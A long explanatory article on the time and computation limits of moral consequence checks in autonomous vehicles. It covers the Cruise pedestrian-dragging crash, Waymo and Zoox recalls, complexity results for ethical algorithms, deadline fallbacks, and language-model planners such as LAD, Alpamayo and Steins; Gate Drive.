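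The robotaxi then stopped with the woman underneath it and set off again about a twentieth of a second later, making her injuries much worse. Cruise's software ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone and chose a response to match, which is fairly close to a consequence check. The ranking depended partly on where the car had been hit. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore treated the crash as a side collision and pulled over to the edge of the road. If it had identified a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

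The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. The car dragged her for about six metres at up to 12 km/h, and might have gone on for 30 metres if her body had not made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault response. Her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. Koopman suggests that the training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. She survived with severe injuries.

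The software was right to rank collisions by likely injury at this stage, but it still made the wrong choice because it had misread the scene. A second check using the same position would have approved the manoeuvre, while one that allowed for doubt about the position would probably have rejected it. Suppose that driving off with somebody under the car has a harm of 1 and blocking a lane for a minute has a harm of 0.001. The car should then stay where it is unless the probability that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. Software that has just hit a person and lost track of them can't reasonably assign a probability that low.

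Koopman proposes a simpler remedy, which is that after hitting anyone, the car should wait for a human to look. Cruise's remote operators were connected within five seconds. Exponent likewise thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the car to pull over so quickly because the city had complained about the company's robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, people at Cruise had decided long before the crash how to balance keeping the road clear against protecting an injured pedestrian, without considering that someone might be under the car.

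Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident an "insane hypothetical", but similar accidents have happened since. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and sent the bicycle into the front of a Waymo, which had already stopped, according to Waymo's account in The Machine Record. The following month, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). Neither account suggests that the Waymo made a mistake, but the accidents show that engineers can misjudge which situations are too strange to plan for.

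### What robotaxis still get wrong

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated each dark intersection as a four-way stop and sometimes asked a remote operator for confirmation before crossing. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) reports that requests arrived faster than the operators could answer them, and that cars sat with their hazard lights blinking, several at the same intersections. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that night, and nobody was hurt.

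This could have happened even if every car had read its surroundings correctly. Stopping to ask an operator is cautious and does little harm when only one car does it. The trouble came from many cars stopping at once, which a forecast covering one car for a few seconds would miss. A consequence check in each car would probably have approved the stop too, unless engineers had given it information about the queue for operators.

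Other failures have involved situations that ought to be familiar. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* also mentions a recall over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. In July, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox issued a recall because smoke could confuse its cars, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

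Finding a problem doesn't always lead to a working fix. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025. A year later, the safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the installation was finished, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This could partly reflect more driving and closer attention. But stopping for a school bus is among the clearest fixed rules in traffic law, and its purpose is obvious without a consequence check.

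Despite these cases, the overall record is very good. Slotkin cites Waymo's own figures, which compare more than 220 million miles driven by its cars with human driving on the same roads. Waymo's cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. There were also 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians, 84% fewer crashes with cyclists, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

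The comparison covers the whole service, including the sensors, driving software, choice of streets and remote operators. It can't isolate the contribution of any one part, so it is not evidence for or against a consequence check. It is also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. Across the United States, roughly 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles of driving, so one would expect only about three deaths in 220 million miles of average human driving, and a few fatal crashes more or fewer would change the result.

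### Why more miles don't empty the set of unseen situations

Waymo's cars have presumably encountered many strange situations by now, but more driving probably won't expose them to every one that could occur.

If a type of situation turns up at random, on average $\lambda$ times per mile, the probability that a fleet hasn't met it after $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. Suppose there are 1,000 types that each turn up once in 100 million miles, and another 1,000 that each turn up once in 10 billion miles.

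| Miles driven | Types never met | Miles until the next new type, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1,089 | 0.8 million |
| 1 billion | 905 | 11 million |
| 10 billion | 368 | 27 million |

More driving helps, but most of the gain comes early, while the fleet is meeting the more common types for the first time. After a billion miles, each remaining type is so rare that it hardly seems worth planning for, but there are so many that the fleet still meets a new one every 11 million miles. If 4,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be about once a month.

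The numbers are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones, because a company can count only the types of situation it has met. If a situation has never occurred in 220 million miles, then with 95% confidence it occurs less than about once in 73 million miles. That is some reassurance about that situation, but not about situations nobody has thought to look for. Counting is also difficult because engineers have to decide which situations belong to the same type. If a Nissan throws a pedestrian into the next lane, they could count that as a new type of situation or as one more pedestrian in the road.

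The set also changes over time. Cities install new signs, people buy new kinds of scooter, and companies expand into regions with different weather. Roff notes that learning systems need many examples of a situation before they handle it well. Something completely new can confuse such a car or make it behave in ways nobody foresaw. Examples of the rarest emergencies are scarce, and simulation only partly makes up for this, because somebody has to think of a situation before simulating it.

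### What the check has to beat

A pre-specified algorithm can't anticipate every consequence, but it may not have to, since human drivers don't either. Slotkin observes that about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day, including the day of the San Francisco blackout, and that those deaths did not make the news. It would be a mistake to keep a safer machine off the road because its failures are unfamiliar.

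That is a strong argument for robotaxis, but a consequence check has to be compared with the same car without the check. At the critical moment, the car in Tempe needed only a simple rule to brake as hard as possible, and the car in San Francisco needed only a simple rule to stay put after hitting someone. To improve on these rules, a check would have had to do as well in these two cases and better in others.

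It could do so even with a fairly unreliable forecast. Suppose braking in the lane would cause a harm of 0.3. The check proposes a swerve that should hurt nobody, but would cause a harm of 0.9 if the forecast is wrong. The swerve causes less harm on average as long as the forecast is wrong less than a third of the time.

To decide when a check should overrule the brakes, engineers would need to know how often such forecasts are wrong in emergencies, not how confident the software is. Neither Uber's nor Cruise's software forecast a collision with the woman its car hit until the last second or two. Engineers have very few moments like those from which to estimate a reliable error rate.

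## How much time and computation a check can have

Even a check with reliable forecasts takes time to run, and the car keeps moving while it does. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m and 1.7 seconds to stop. If something appears 12 m ahead and the car brakes at once, it will reach the obstacle at no more than walking pace. If it first runs the check for half a second, it covers 6.9 m at full speed, has 5.1 m left for braking, and hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h.

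The first moments of delay add the most to the speed of impact, because the energy left at impact grows in proportion to the delay and the speed grows with the square root of the delay. Deliberating for a tenth of a second already means an impact at about 17 km/h. The consequence engine in Winfield's robots repeated its check every half second, which would be much too slow here, and a large language model may take even longer.

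The car can avoid most of this loss by braking while it computes. If the check concludes that braking was right, the car has lost nothing. But suppose the obstacle is 10 m away, so that even immediate braking ends in a collision at about 21 km/h. A car that swerves at once, accelerating sideways at 8 m/s², moves two metres across in about 0.71 seconds, just before it would reach the obstacle at 0.72 seconds. If it brakes for half a second first, it has about 0.4 seconds left, which is too little to complete the swerve. Tyres also have to divide their grip between slowing and turning, so a car braking as hard as it can has little grip left for steering.

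As a compromise, the car can brake at half strength while the check runs. If the obstacle is 12 m away and the car brakes at 4 m/s² for the half second the check takes, then fully, it hits at about 26 km/h but keeps some ability to steer during that half second. Whichever setting engineers choose, braking during the check is a fixed rule that makes part of the decision before the check has finished. It also creates a risk that the car will be hit from behind because of a false alarm.

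### Each further decision multiplies the work

Suppose a car has 30 possible actions, each a combination of steering and braking, and can choose one five times in the next few seconds. There are 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible sequences. If the software took a microsecond to forecast and score each one, checking them all would take 24 seconds. If two other road users could each do any of three things at every step, there would be about 1.4 trillion combinations, and the same computer would need more than two weeks.

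Planners therefore examine only a small part of this tree of futures and prune the rest. Some pruning can be done without discarding the best sequence. If a sequence's penalty can never fall as the sequence gets longer, the planner can drop it once its penalty exceeds the total for the best complete sequence found so far.

Planners can also merge sequences of decisions that bring the car to nearly the same place at the same speed. If there are 1,000 such states to tell apart at each step, five decisions take about 120,000 evaluations instead of 24 million. But the planner then has to choose which of the merged histories to keep before it can compare their risks over the whole journey. Suppose one history puts a cyclist at a risk of 0.03 and another puts two pedestrians at 0.02 each. A planner that minimises total risk keeps the first. If the rest of the journey adds 0.03 to the cyclist's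 risk either way, the cyclist ends up at 0.06. Under the discarded history, nobody's risk would have been above 0.03, so somebody who cares most about the worst-off person would have preferred it.

Engineers may have good reasons for taking other shortcuts, but these also involve deciding which consequences count. Ending the forecast after three seconds gives later harm no weight, and leaving out collisions between other people, as Cruise's software did, treats those collisions as impossible.

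Scoring possible paths also takes time. *Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025), a paper on robot arms, notes that a planner with time to spare can find several paths and choose between them by length or safety, but that evaluating such criteria is often too slow for real-time use. A moral score would presumably be harder to calculate than the length of a path.

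Engineers can do some of the work when they design the vehicle. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) lets a vehicle plan quickly by using a simplified model of its own motion. Engineers calculate beforehand how far the real vehicle could stray from such a plan, so that it can leave a large enough margin. They don't need to know the surroundings in advance, because the calculation concerns only the vehicle and disturbances such as wind. It is harder to see how anyone could calculate moral consequences beforehand, because they depend on who is nearby.

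### What makes a moral problem hard to compute

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem, regardless of the computer's speed. If a planner scores each option once, twice as many options mean twice as much work. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. The work for the tree of futures grows faster than any fixed power, because each additional decision multiplies it by 30.

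Harder problems fall into several classes. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may take very long to find one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that class. Nobody has a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this is unproved. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

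A consequentialist's problem can be hard even with perfect forecasts. Choosing the best of ten actions takes ten forecasts, but if the actions can be combined, there are 1,023 combinations, and if their order matters there are almost ten million. Making the forecasts is also hard. Working out exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. The partially observed decision process that Roff expects cars to use is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps and undecidable over an unlimited number. If other drivers are also trying to predict the car, a planner that considers four models of another driver and reasons four levels deep about what each expects of the other has 256 of these decision problems to solve.

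Software can follow a stored rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" in a single step, which takes much less computation than weighing consequences. But it must be able to recognise X, and Y must be right in every case of X, so the work shifts to meeting those conditions. A machine that has to derive its duties by logic instead needs a hard computation too, because checking whether a conclusion holds in the standard logics of possibility and necessity is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on the system. Some deontologists also want rules that everyone could accept. One way to model this is to find the stable pattern of behaviour that benefits everyone most, which is also NP-hard. Traffic law sets one workable pattern, such as which side to drive on, so drivers don't have to search for one, though it may not be the best.

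Virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character before rules or results, holds that people acquire moral skill through practice. Training is the closest equivalent in a machine. A trained network can respond quickly, so the hard part is learning. Suppose one of $N$ candidate policies is right and each training example shows the correct action. Under a standard bound, $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$ examples are enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the engineers will tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance that learning fails. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 1,700 examples for an error rate of 1%, and about 168,000 for an error rate of one in 10,000.

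These numbers are encouragingly small, but the bound applies only if cars meet the same mix of situations on the road as in the training data. It also doesn't cover how long it takes to find the right policy among the candidates, which can be NP-hard. No learning method can do well in every possible world, so engineers have to build in assumptions about which situations resemble each other, and for moral learning some of those assumptions will be moral.

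Researchers disagree on whether checking rules takes less computation than weighing consequences. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, compared three ways of evaluating an action. He found that hedonism, which looks only at pleasure, was the least complex, and that consequentialism and deontology were in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both took exponential time in the worst case. They contrast this with a later analysis of whole plans, in which checking duties took time proportional to the plan's length and applying utilitarianism was PSPACE-complete.

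The disagreement probably arises because each analysis assumes the rules have a different job. A program can check a plan for forbidden actions in one pass, whereas a utilitarian check must also determine whether another plan would have turned out better. A duty to prevent harm would also require the program to forecast outcomes.

Stenseke and Balkenius also ran a small experiment with ten artificial situations, in which each available action had a random value between −40 and +40. One program tried every action in a situation and then compared all the values each time that situation came up. Another took the first action with a positive value, which was faster but often missed the best one. A third also tried every action but then saved the best one as a rule, and it reached the same values as the first program with a twentieth of the computation. That saving depends on the same ten situations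 recurring unchanged, and a car can't try every action in a crash to find out which is best.

In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks propose a method between following a rule and doing a full calculation. They think people with limited time should follow moral maxims but may override them in circumstances they can describe precisely. In a car, the maxim could be to brake in lane, and the software would spend time on alternatives only if it detected one of the listed exceptions. Designers would still have to write the exceptions beforehand, so the check would be faster but would depend on them just as much.

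### How many people, and how far ahead

A check that can't examine everything can economise by considering fewer people or by following the consequences less far. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, a 2026 workshop paper, turn this into a formula. They define breadth, $b$, as the number of separate people or things the model represents plus the number of interactions between them, and depth, $H$, as the number of steps it looks ahead. Their simplified cost is

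$$\text{Cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^{p}$$

where the first term pays for representing the scene and the second for simulating it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and $p$ is at least 1.

Suppose five road users all affect each other. There are five individuals and ten pairs, so the breadth is 15. With ten road users, it is 55. If simulation takes most of the computing time and $p$ is 1, a computer that could look six seconds ahead with five road users can look only about 1.6 seconds ahead with ten. The trade-off is steep because the number of interactions grows faster than the number of road users. Leaving the interactions out would save time, but the forecast would then miss the same kind of collision that Cruise's did.

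Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with an online platform that can sanction two extremists, or the two extremists and a third user who connects them to moderates. Sanctioning all three seems better over two steps, but resentment makes it the worse choice over ten. A planner that treats the three users as a single group also goes wrong, however far ahead it looks, because it can't sanction only the two extremists. Similarly, a car that merges a cyclist and a parked van into one obstacle can't evaluate hitting only the van.

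Kanwal and colleagues deliberately left out of the formula the time and computation needed to search through alternative sequences. In driving, this search may well take the most time and computation, so the real trade-off is probably harsher than the formula shows.

Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as different ways of using limited time and computation, in sketches they call caricatures. A utilitarian considers many people at moderate depth, while a contractualist considers a few people in depth, asking whether each could reasonably object. A deontologist saves effort by ruling out options before the search begins. Someone following virtue ethics relies on a policy learned earlier instead of forecasting at the time, which suits decisions that have to be made immediately.

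The framework is helpful for thinking about software but less convincing as an account of the moral theories, because it measures every strategy by how close it comes to the best achievable welfare. A deontologist who refuses to steer into a bystander would still refuse with unlimited computing power, since the refusal isn't an attempt to save computing time.

### The halting-problem argument

Complexity results don't rule out that a machine would eventually finish its moral reasoning. In *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that for some machines, nobody can guarantee that they will ever finish.

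The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a second program that takes a program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish when run on its own code. If the checker predicts that it would finish, the second program loops forever, and if the checker predicts that it wouldn't, the second program stops. When the second program is given its own code, the checker is wrong either way.

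Passamonti applies Turing's theorem to machines that infer their moral principles from data. Such a machine has to decide whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether the action fits the machine's earlier moral commitments. His definition requires a moral agent to be able to reach new decisions in all circumstances and within the time available. But nobody can inspect the principles the machine has learned, and the theorem implies that no separate "Moral Checking Machine" can establish in advance that the learning machine will always reach an answer. Passamonti concludes that the learning machine can't be a moral agent. He leaves open whether the argument also covers machines whose principles people wrote down.

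Passamonti's example is a military drone that is committed to destroying aircraft on a base, limiting collateral damage, and respecting international law. After the drone selects a strike, civilians gather around the target. The software starts to re-evaluate the strike, but the calculation doesn't finish, and the drone carries out the strike because that was the last action it had selected. Passamonti contrasts this with a human operator, who would always decide something, even if only to continue.

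The danger in the example is real, but Turing's theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem rules out a single checker that works for *all* programs, and engineers can still prove that a particular program finishes. A typical neural network, for instance, has a fixed number of layers and performs a fixed number of operations, so we can know that it will give an answer even if nobody understands why it gives the one it does. Many of the machines that Passamonti has in mind are likewise impossible to interpret but possible to time.

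Engineers can set a time limit on a check that might otherwise run forever. The car runs the check for, say, 50 milliseconds and then acts on the best answer so far, or on a fallback if there is none, so it always has an action to take. Whether a program will ever finish may be undecidable, but engineers can find out whether it finishes within 50 milliseconds by running it for that long.

Passamonti could reply that an action chosen by a timeout isn't a moral decision, since he says a machine that lets an earlier plan run on isn't acting morally. That is a fair criticism of the drone, whose designers made "carry on with the strike" the fallback. It has less force against a car that has compared ten of its 30 options using the latest information and takes the best of those ten. If the drone's designers had made "abort" the fallback, the civilians would have been spared even though the calculation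 never ended. The contrast with human operators doesn't help the argument much either, because a startled person may freeze and do nothing.

This shows only that the halting problem doesn't prevent a car from reasoning morally, not that a car can do so. A weak check doesn't need to be a moral agent in any case.

### Acting on the best answer so far

Robot planners already work to deadlines. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), the robot has a fixed time in each round to find a new plan. If it fails, it brakes to a stop and waits until it has one. Every plan includes coming to a stop, so the robot already has a fallback when time runs out.

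*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes three fallbacks for when the main calculation is late. The car can take the latest safe path from the current round, continue with a part of the previous plan that is still valid, or follow a separately calculated path to a safe stop. The second resembles what the drone did, except that the car must first confirm that the old plan is still safe.

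A stronger version requires a fallback before the car acts. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) samples possible plans and follows a "hopeful" one only if, at the next step, the car would still have a safe way out whatever other road users did. Otherwise, it takes the way out it found a step earlier. If the car starts out safe and the calculation covers every movement the others could make, it always has a safe path. But in practice the planner assumes that the others follow traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover a bus on the wrong side of the road.

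A consequence check should also keep improving its best answer so far as time allows. Computer scientists call a method that does this an anytime algorithm. *T*ε* (2022), a paper on planning fast routes for vehicles that can't turn sharply, suggests how its own method could become one. The planner would first find a route quickly by allowing it to be much slower than the best one. It would then tighten that limit for as long as it had time, reusing its earlier work.

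The order in which software calculates moral scores matters. If it examines 30 options one at a time and runs out of time after ten, whoever wrote the list has decided which 20 it ignores. Comparing a swerve forecast one second ahead with braking forecast three seconds ahead is also unfair, because the shorter forecast leaves less time for anyone to be hurt. The software can avoid both problems by examining all options one decision deep, then all of them two deep, and so on, and always acting on the last complete round. Repeating the earlier rounds adds little work. With 30 actions per decision, the first four rounds together add only about 3% to the work of the fifth.

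### What worst-case results mean for a few seconds of driving

Complexity results describe how work grows as problems get larger, usually for the hardest problem of each size, but a car in an emergency faces one problem of limited size. Suppose it compares 30 actions, each held for five seconds, and checks for collisions with 20 road users at every tenth of a second. Those 30,000 calculations would take 0.03 seconds at a microsecond each, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 cm in that time. Predicting where the road users will go would take longer, but a weak check like this seems feasible.

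If the car may change its action once along the way, the same check takes 0.9 seconds without pruning, which is too long. So the growth in computation matters even when the car plans only a few seconds ahead. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer 30 times as fast can check only one decision further ahead in the same time.

The results also concern exact answers, or approximations with guaranteed accuracy, for every possible case, and some cases are much easier. If each event depends only on the one before it, like cars braking one after another in a queue, the probabilities are quick to calculate. A crowded junction has fewer such shortcuts. A check can also be useful without finding the best possible action, as long as it finds one better than braking. But it then provides no assurance about how much better the unexamined options might have been.

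A car can also gain time by slowing down before an emergency. At 30 km/h it stops in about 4.3 m, so if something appears 12 m ahead, it can compute for 0.9 seconds before braking and still stop in time.

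## Language models that reason while driving

The checks described so far all depend on people listing the bad outcomes beforehand. Language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, seem to manage without such a list. Understanding AI gives the example of a police officer directing traffic around a crashed car. A model that accepts images as well as text can describe the scene and work out what the officer wants, even if no engineer wrote a rule about it. It can also give reasons. If asked whether to steer into the motorcyclist with the helmet, it might well reply with Goodall's objection.

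That looks closer to the strong reading of the reflective consequence check, in which the check identifies moral considerations that nobody gave it. The resemblance is partly misleading, because people have written about the helmet case for over a decade and the model probably learned the objection from them. Unlike with a harm formula, though, the engineers who built the car need not have thought of the objection themselves. It would matter on the road only if the model produced it in time and it changed the steering.

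A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer reasoning delays the driving plan. To deal with this, engineers have tried having the model write a few words before each plan, choose a plan several seconds early, or write the driving rules before the car sets off.

### A few words before each plan

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes LAD, a planner that puts a small language model inside the control loop. The model receives the map and nearby objects as structured data rather than camera images. It can write some text about the scene before it reaches a special marker, and then it picks a path from a fixed set. If time is short, the software inserts the marker immediately, and the model still returns a complete path.

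LAD takes 43 milliseconds when it generates no text, 102 when it generates up to ten tokens, and 222 when it generates up to 40. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.6, 1.4 and 3.1 metres in those times. Ghosh and colleagues measured the times on a workstation graphics card, using a model that is tiny by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Ten tokens make about seven English words, enough for "pedestrians crossing, slow down and give way". LAD learned to write planning text roughly like this, naming the type of scene and the manoeuvre. Forty tokens would be just about enough to list the three options on Goodall's bridge and who would be hurt under each, but not to weigh them. At LAD's rate of about 4 milliseconds per extra token, a 100-token argument would take almost half a second.

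*XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces reasoning written in English with two to six special tokens, each of which stands for something the car can act on, such as a driving intention. This fits more reasoning into less time. But designers choose the tokens beforehand, so they can't represent a consideration that nobody anticipated.

It is also unclear how much language contributes to the driving. On a set of difficult simulated scenarios, adding language to LAD's training raised its score from 68.90 to 70.77. Giving an earlier version information about stationary objects such as barriers and cones had raised the score by almost nine points. RAD, a rule-based planner that Ghosh and colleagues built without a language model, scored 80.53. On a second set of scenarios, with blocked roads and more interaction between vehicles, RAD scored 72 and a combination of the two planners scored 74. Apparently, a planner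 that can change lanes can handle many situations that seem to require understanding.

A driving model may benefit from training on written reasoning without needing to use such text when it acts. *TacitVLA* (2026) tested a model whose action-producing part never receives the text written for the current decision. On four benchmarks covering robot arms and driving, it matched a version that did use the text, with up to 3.4 times less delay, and outperformed the same architecture trained without reasoning by up to 17.1%. In that design, the text can't affect the current action, so any moral reasoning could influence the action only through training.

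### Choosing among futures several seconds early

A larger language model can take several seconds to answer, so *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) queries it early and stores the answer. The software simulates several futures for each action the car could take on a highway. In some futures everyone drives normally. In others a neighbouring vehicle is driven badly, for instance by braking hard or cutting in, or a hazard such as a blocked lane appears. A fixed formula scores and shortlists the futures, and the language model picks one.

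The model's choice comes with an expiry time, a fallback action, and conditions that the software can check without the model. These conditions might be that the gap ahead stays above 12 metres and that no collision is less than two seconds away. The car follows the chosen future only while the conditions hold. If one fails, the car switches to the fallback within one step and queries the model again.

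Qiu and Schotten calculate the "effective lag" as the total time the model calls take minus the horizon, which is how long the car may reuse a choice. Their results with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, were as follows. The third column gives the total calling time, calculated from the other two.

| Horizon | Effective lag | Time taken by the calls | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
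| 2 s | 1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

The model always took about four seconds to answer, and the lag reached zero when the car was allowed to use each answer for four seconds. At 68.7 km/h, the car travels 76 metres in that time. Using each answer for that long is a sensible way to handle slow advice, but even with zero lag, the advice may not account for what has just happened.

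The experiment can't show whether the method makes driving safer. Each setting had ten runs of 20 one-second steps, and no run at any horizon ended in a collision. With ten collision-free runs out of ten, the true success rate could still be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. The same model also had no collisions when it was asked for an action at every step, with no stored choice, and it took just under a second per answer.

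The stored choice is similar to what Winfield's robots needed, a commitment with stated grounds for abandoning it. But it didn't reliably stop the car from switching between actions. The switching rate was 2.5% with a one-second horizon, 11% with four seconds, and 2.5% with twelve.

In an emergency like the one on Goodall's bridge, the language model would not control the car's response. When the bus veers across, a condition fails and the car takes a fallback based on gaps and collision times. None of the conditions concerns who is on the bus. The model could still have helped earlier, perhaps by choosing a future in which the car slowed down before the bridge.

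*Thinking While Driving* (Tan and Fan, 2025) also has cars reason while moving, but only to choose routes. Simulated cars query a language model about the next junction while still driving toward it. In dense traffic, this cut the average wait at a junction from 3.45 to 0.75 seconds. If the answer is late, the car waits at the junction, which works for route planning but not when a crash is imminent.

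### Having the model write the rules

*ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model before the drive rather than during it. The model describes driving tactics in ordinary language, then turns them into a decision tree, a program that checks a series of conditions in the traffic to choose an action. The tree controls a car in a simulator. After a collision, the model uses a record of what happened to determine whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and revises whichever was.

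The finished tree takes less than a microsecond per decision. DiLu, an earlier system that calls a language model at every step, took 12 to 14 seconds per decision in the same tests. The simulator must have waited for it, since the car was supposed to decide once a second. Even with that advantage, DiLu drove for less time without a crash. Over 20 scenarios, it averaged 23.0 seconds in the easiest traffic, compared with 25.2 for the tree, and 10.1 seconds in the hardest, compared with 13.6.

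Those are poor results for real driving, but the simulated highway is unusually harsh. The car can't slow below 72 km/h, so the tests are little guide to how a car would perform if its fallback were to brake to a stop in its lane.

This approach moves all the deliberation back to design time. As Tan and Fan point out, it gains speed by giving up live reasoning. The car follows fixed rules, which can have the same gaps as rules written by people. But a model can spend hours on a case that a car would have to settle in a tenth of a second, and people can read and correct the result before anyone rides in the car.

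The decision tree gets harder to read as traffic gets denser. When Zeng and colleagues asked for an assertive driving style and raised the traffic density from 0.75 to 1.25 on the simulator's scale, the tree grew only from 49 to 65 nodes, but its depth, the longest chain of questions before an action, rose from 10 to 34. An engineer could easily check any one question and still miss how 34 of them interact.

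### Reasoning models in real vehicles

Waymo has a language model in its cars but doesn't let it drive alone. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), such models are good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control, and on their own they lack spatial awareness. The model therefore gives "hints" about a scene, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean, while a faster system combines the sensor readings and handles immediate reactions. A diagram in slides by Waymo shows the language model passing "rationales" as well as descriptions to the part that generates driving actions, but it doesn't show how much a rationale can change those actions.

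Much of the computationally intensive reasoning happens before the car is on the road. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do. The car therefore benefits from reasoning it couldn't do itself in the time available.

A separate layer checks every proposed path for collision risks and violations of physical limits or traffic law, and can block it. Waymo says this layer also uses AI, including techniques inspired by generative models, but its description doesn't mention comparing injuries to different people.

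Other companies are giving a single network more of the driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which the companies describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo told Axios that the purely end-to-end systems it had tried didn't meet its safety standard at its scale. All of these companies are describing their own systems, so their claims don't establish how well such reasoning works.

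NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation linking something it has seen to a driving decision, then produces a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA wanted the explanations to show why a manoeuvre is safe and legal, and criticises earlier training data for vague advice such as telling the car to be cautious. Compared with a version that produced only paths, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulations where its actions affected what happened next, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

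NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to get from input to path. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 717 milliseconds for a later version, the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, on a powerful workstation card, and cut this to 151 with little loss of accuracy. At 50 km/h, that reduces the distance the car travels during one decision from 10 metres to about two. The 99-millisecond figure can't be fairly compared with the other two because it comes from a different version and set-up.

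Most of the delay comes from writing the explanations. In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh (2026) found that most tokens in Alpamayo's explanations follow predictably from how the car has been moving, and only a small fraction reflect something unexpected. Dinh used a faster model for the predictable parts and kept the original for the rest, which made the reasoning step about four times as fast.

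*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving systems, argues that a car should also be selective across decisions, reasoning at length only when it needs to, such as when it is uncertain or its candidate plans conflict. That would save a lot of computation in ordinary traffic. But a car is likely to be uncertain and have conflicting plans just before a crash, when it has the least time to reason.

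General-purpose models are much further from being able to drive. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them by having them steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, at no more than 3.5 metres per second. The car could keep moving while the model worked out its next command. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and the other two never passed the first corner. These models can discuss the trolley problem fluently, but weighing the consequences of a manoeuvre also requires tracking where the car is relative to the objects around it.

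### Agreement with human answers

Even if the models were fast enough, it would still matter whether their moral judgements were any good. Agreement with people's judgements is the easiest thing to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations on crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected 40 million human decisions. Most configurations answered 10,000 dilemmas, but those that reason at length answered 5,000.

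The dilemmas vary nine factors: the age, sex, social status, fitness and number of those at risk, whether they are humans or pets, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve. Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor influenced a model's choices, then measured the distance between those nine numbers and the corresponding numbers for humans.

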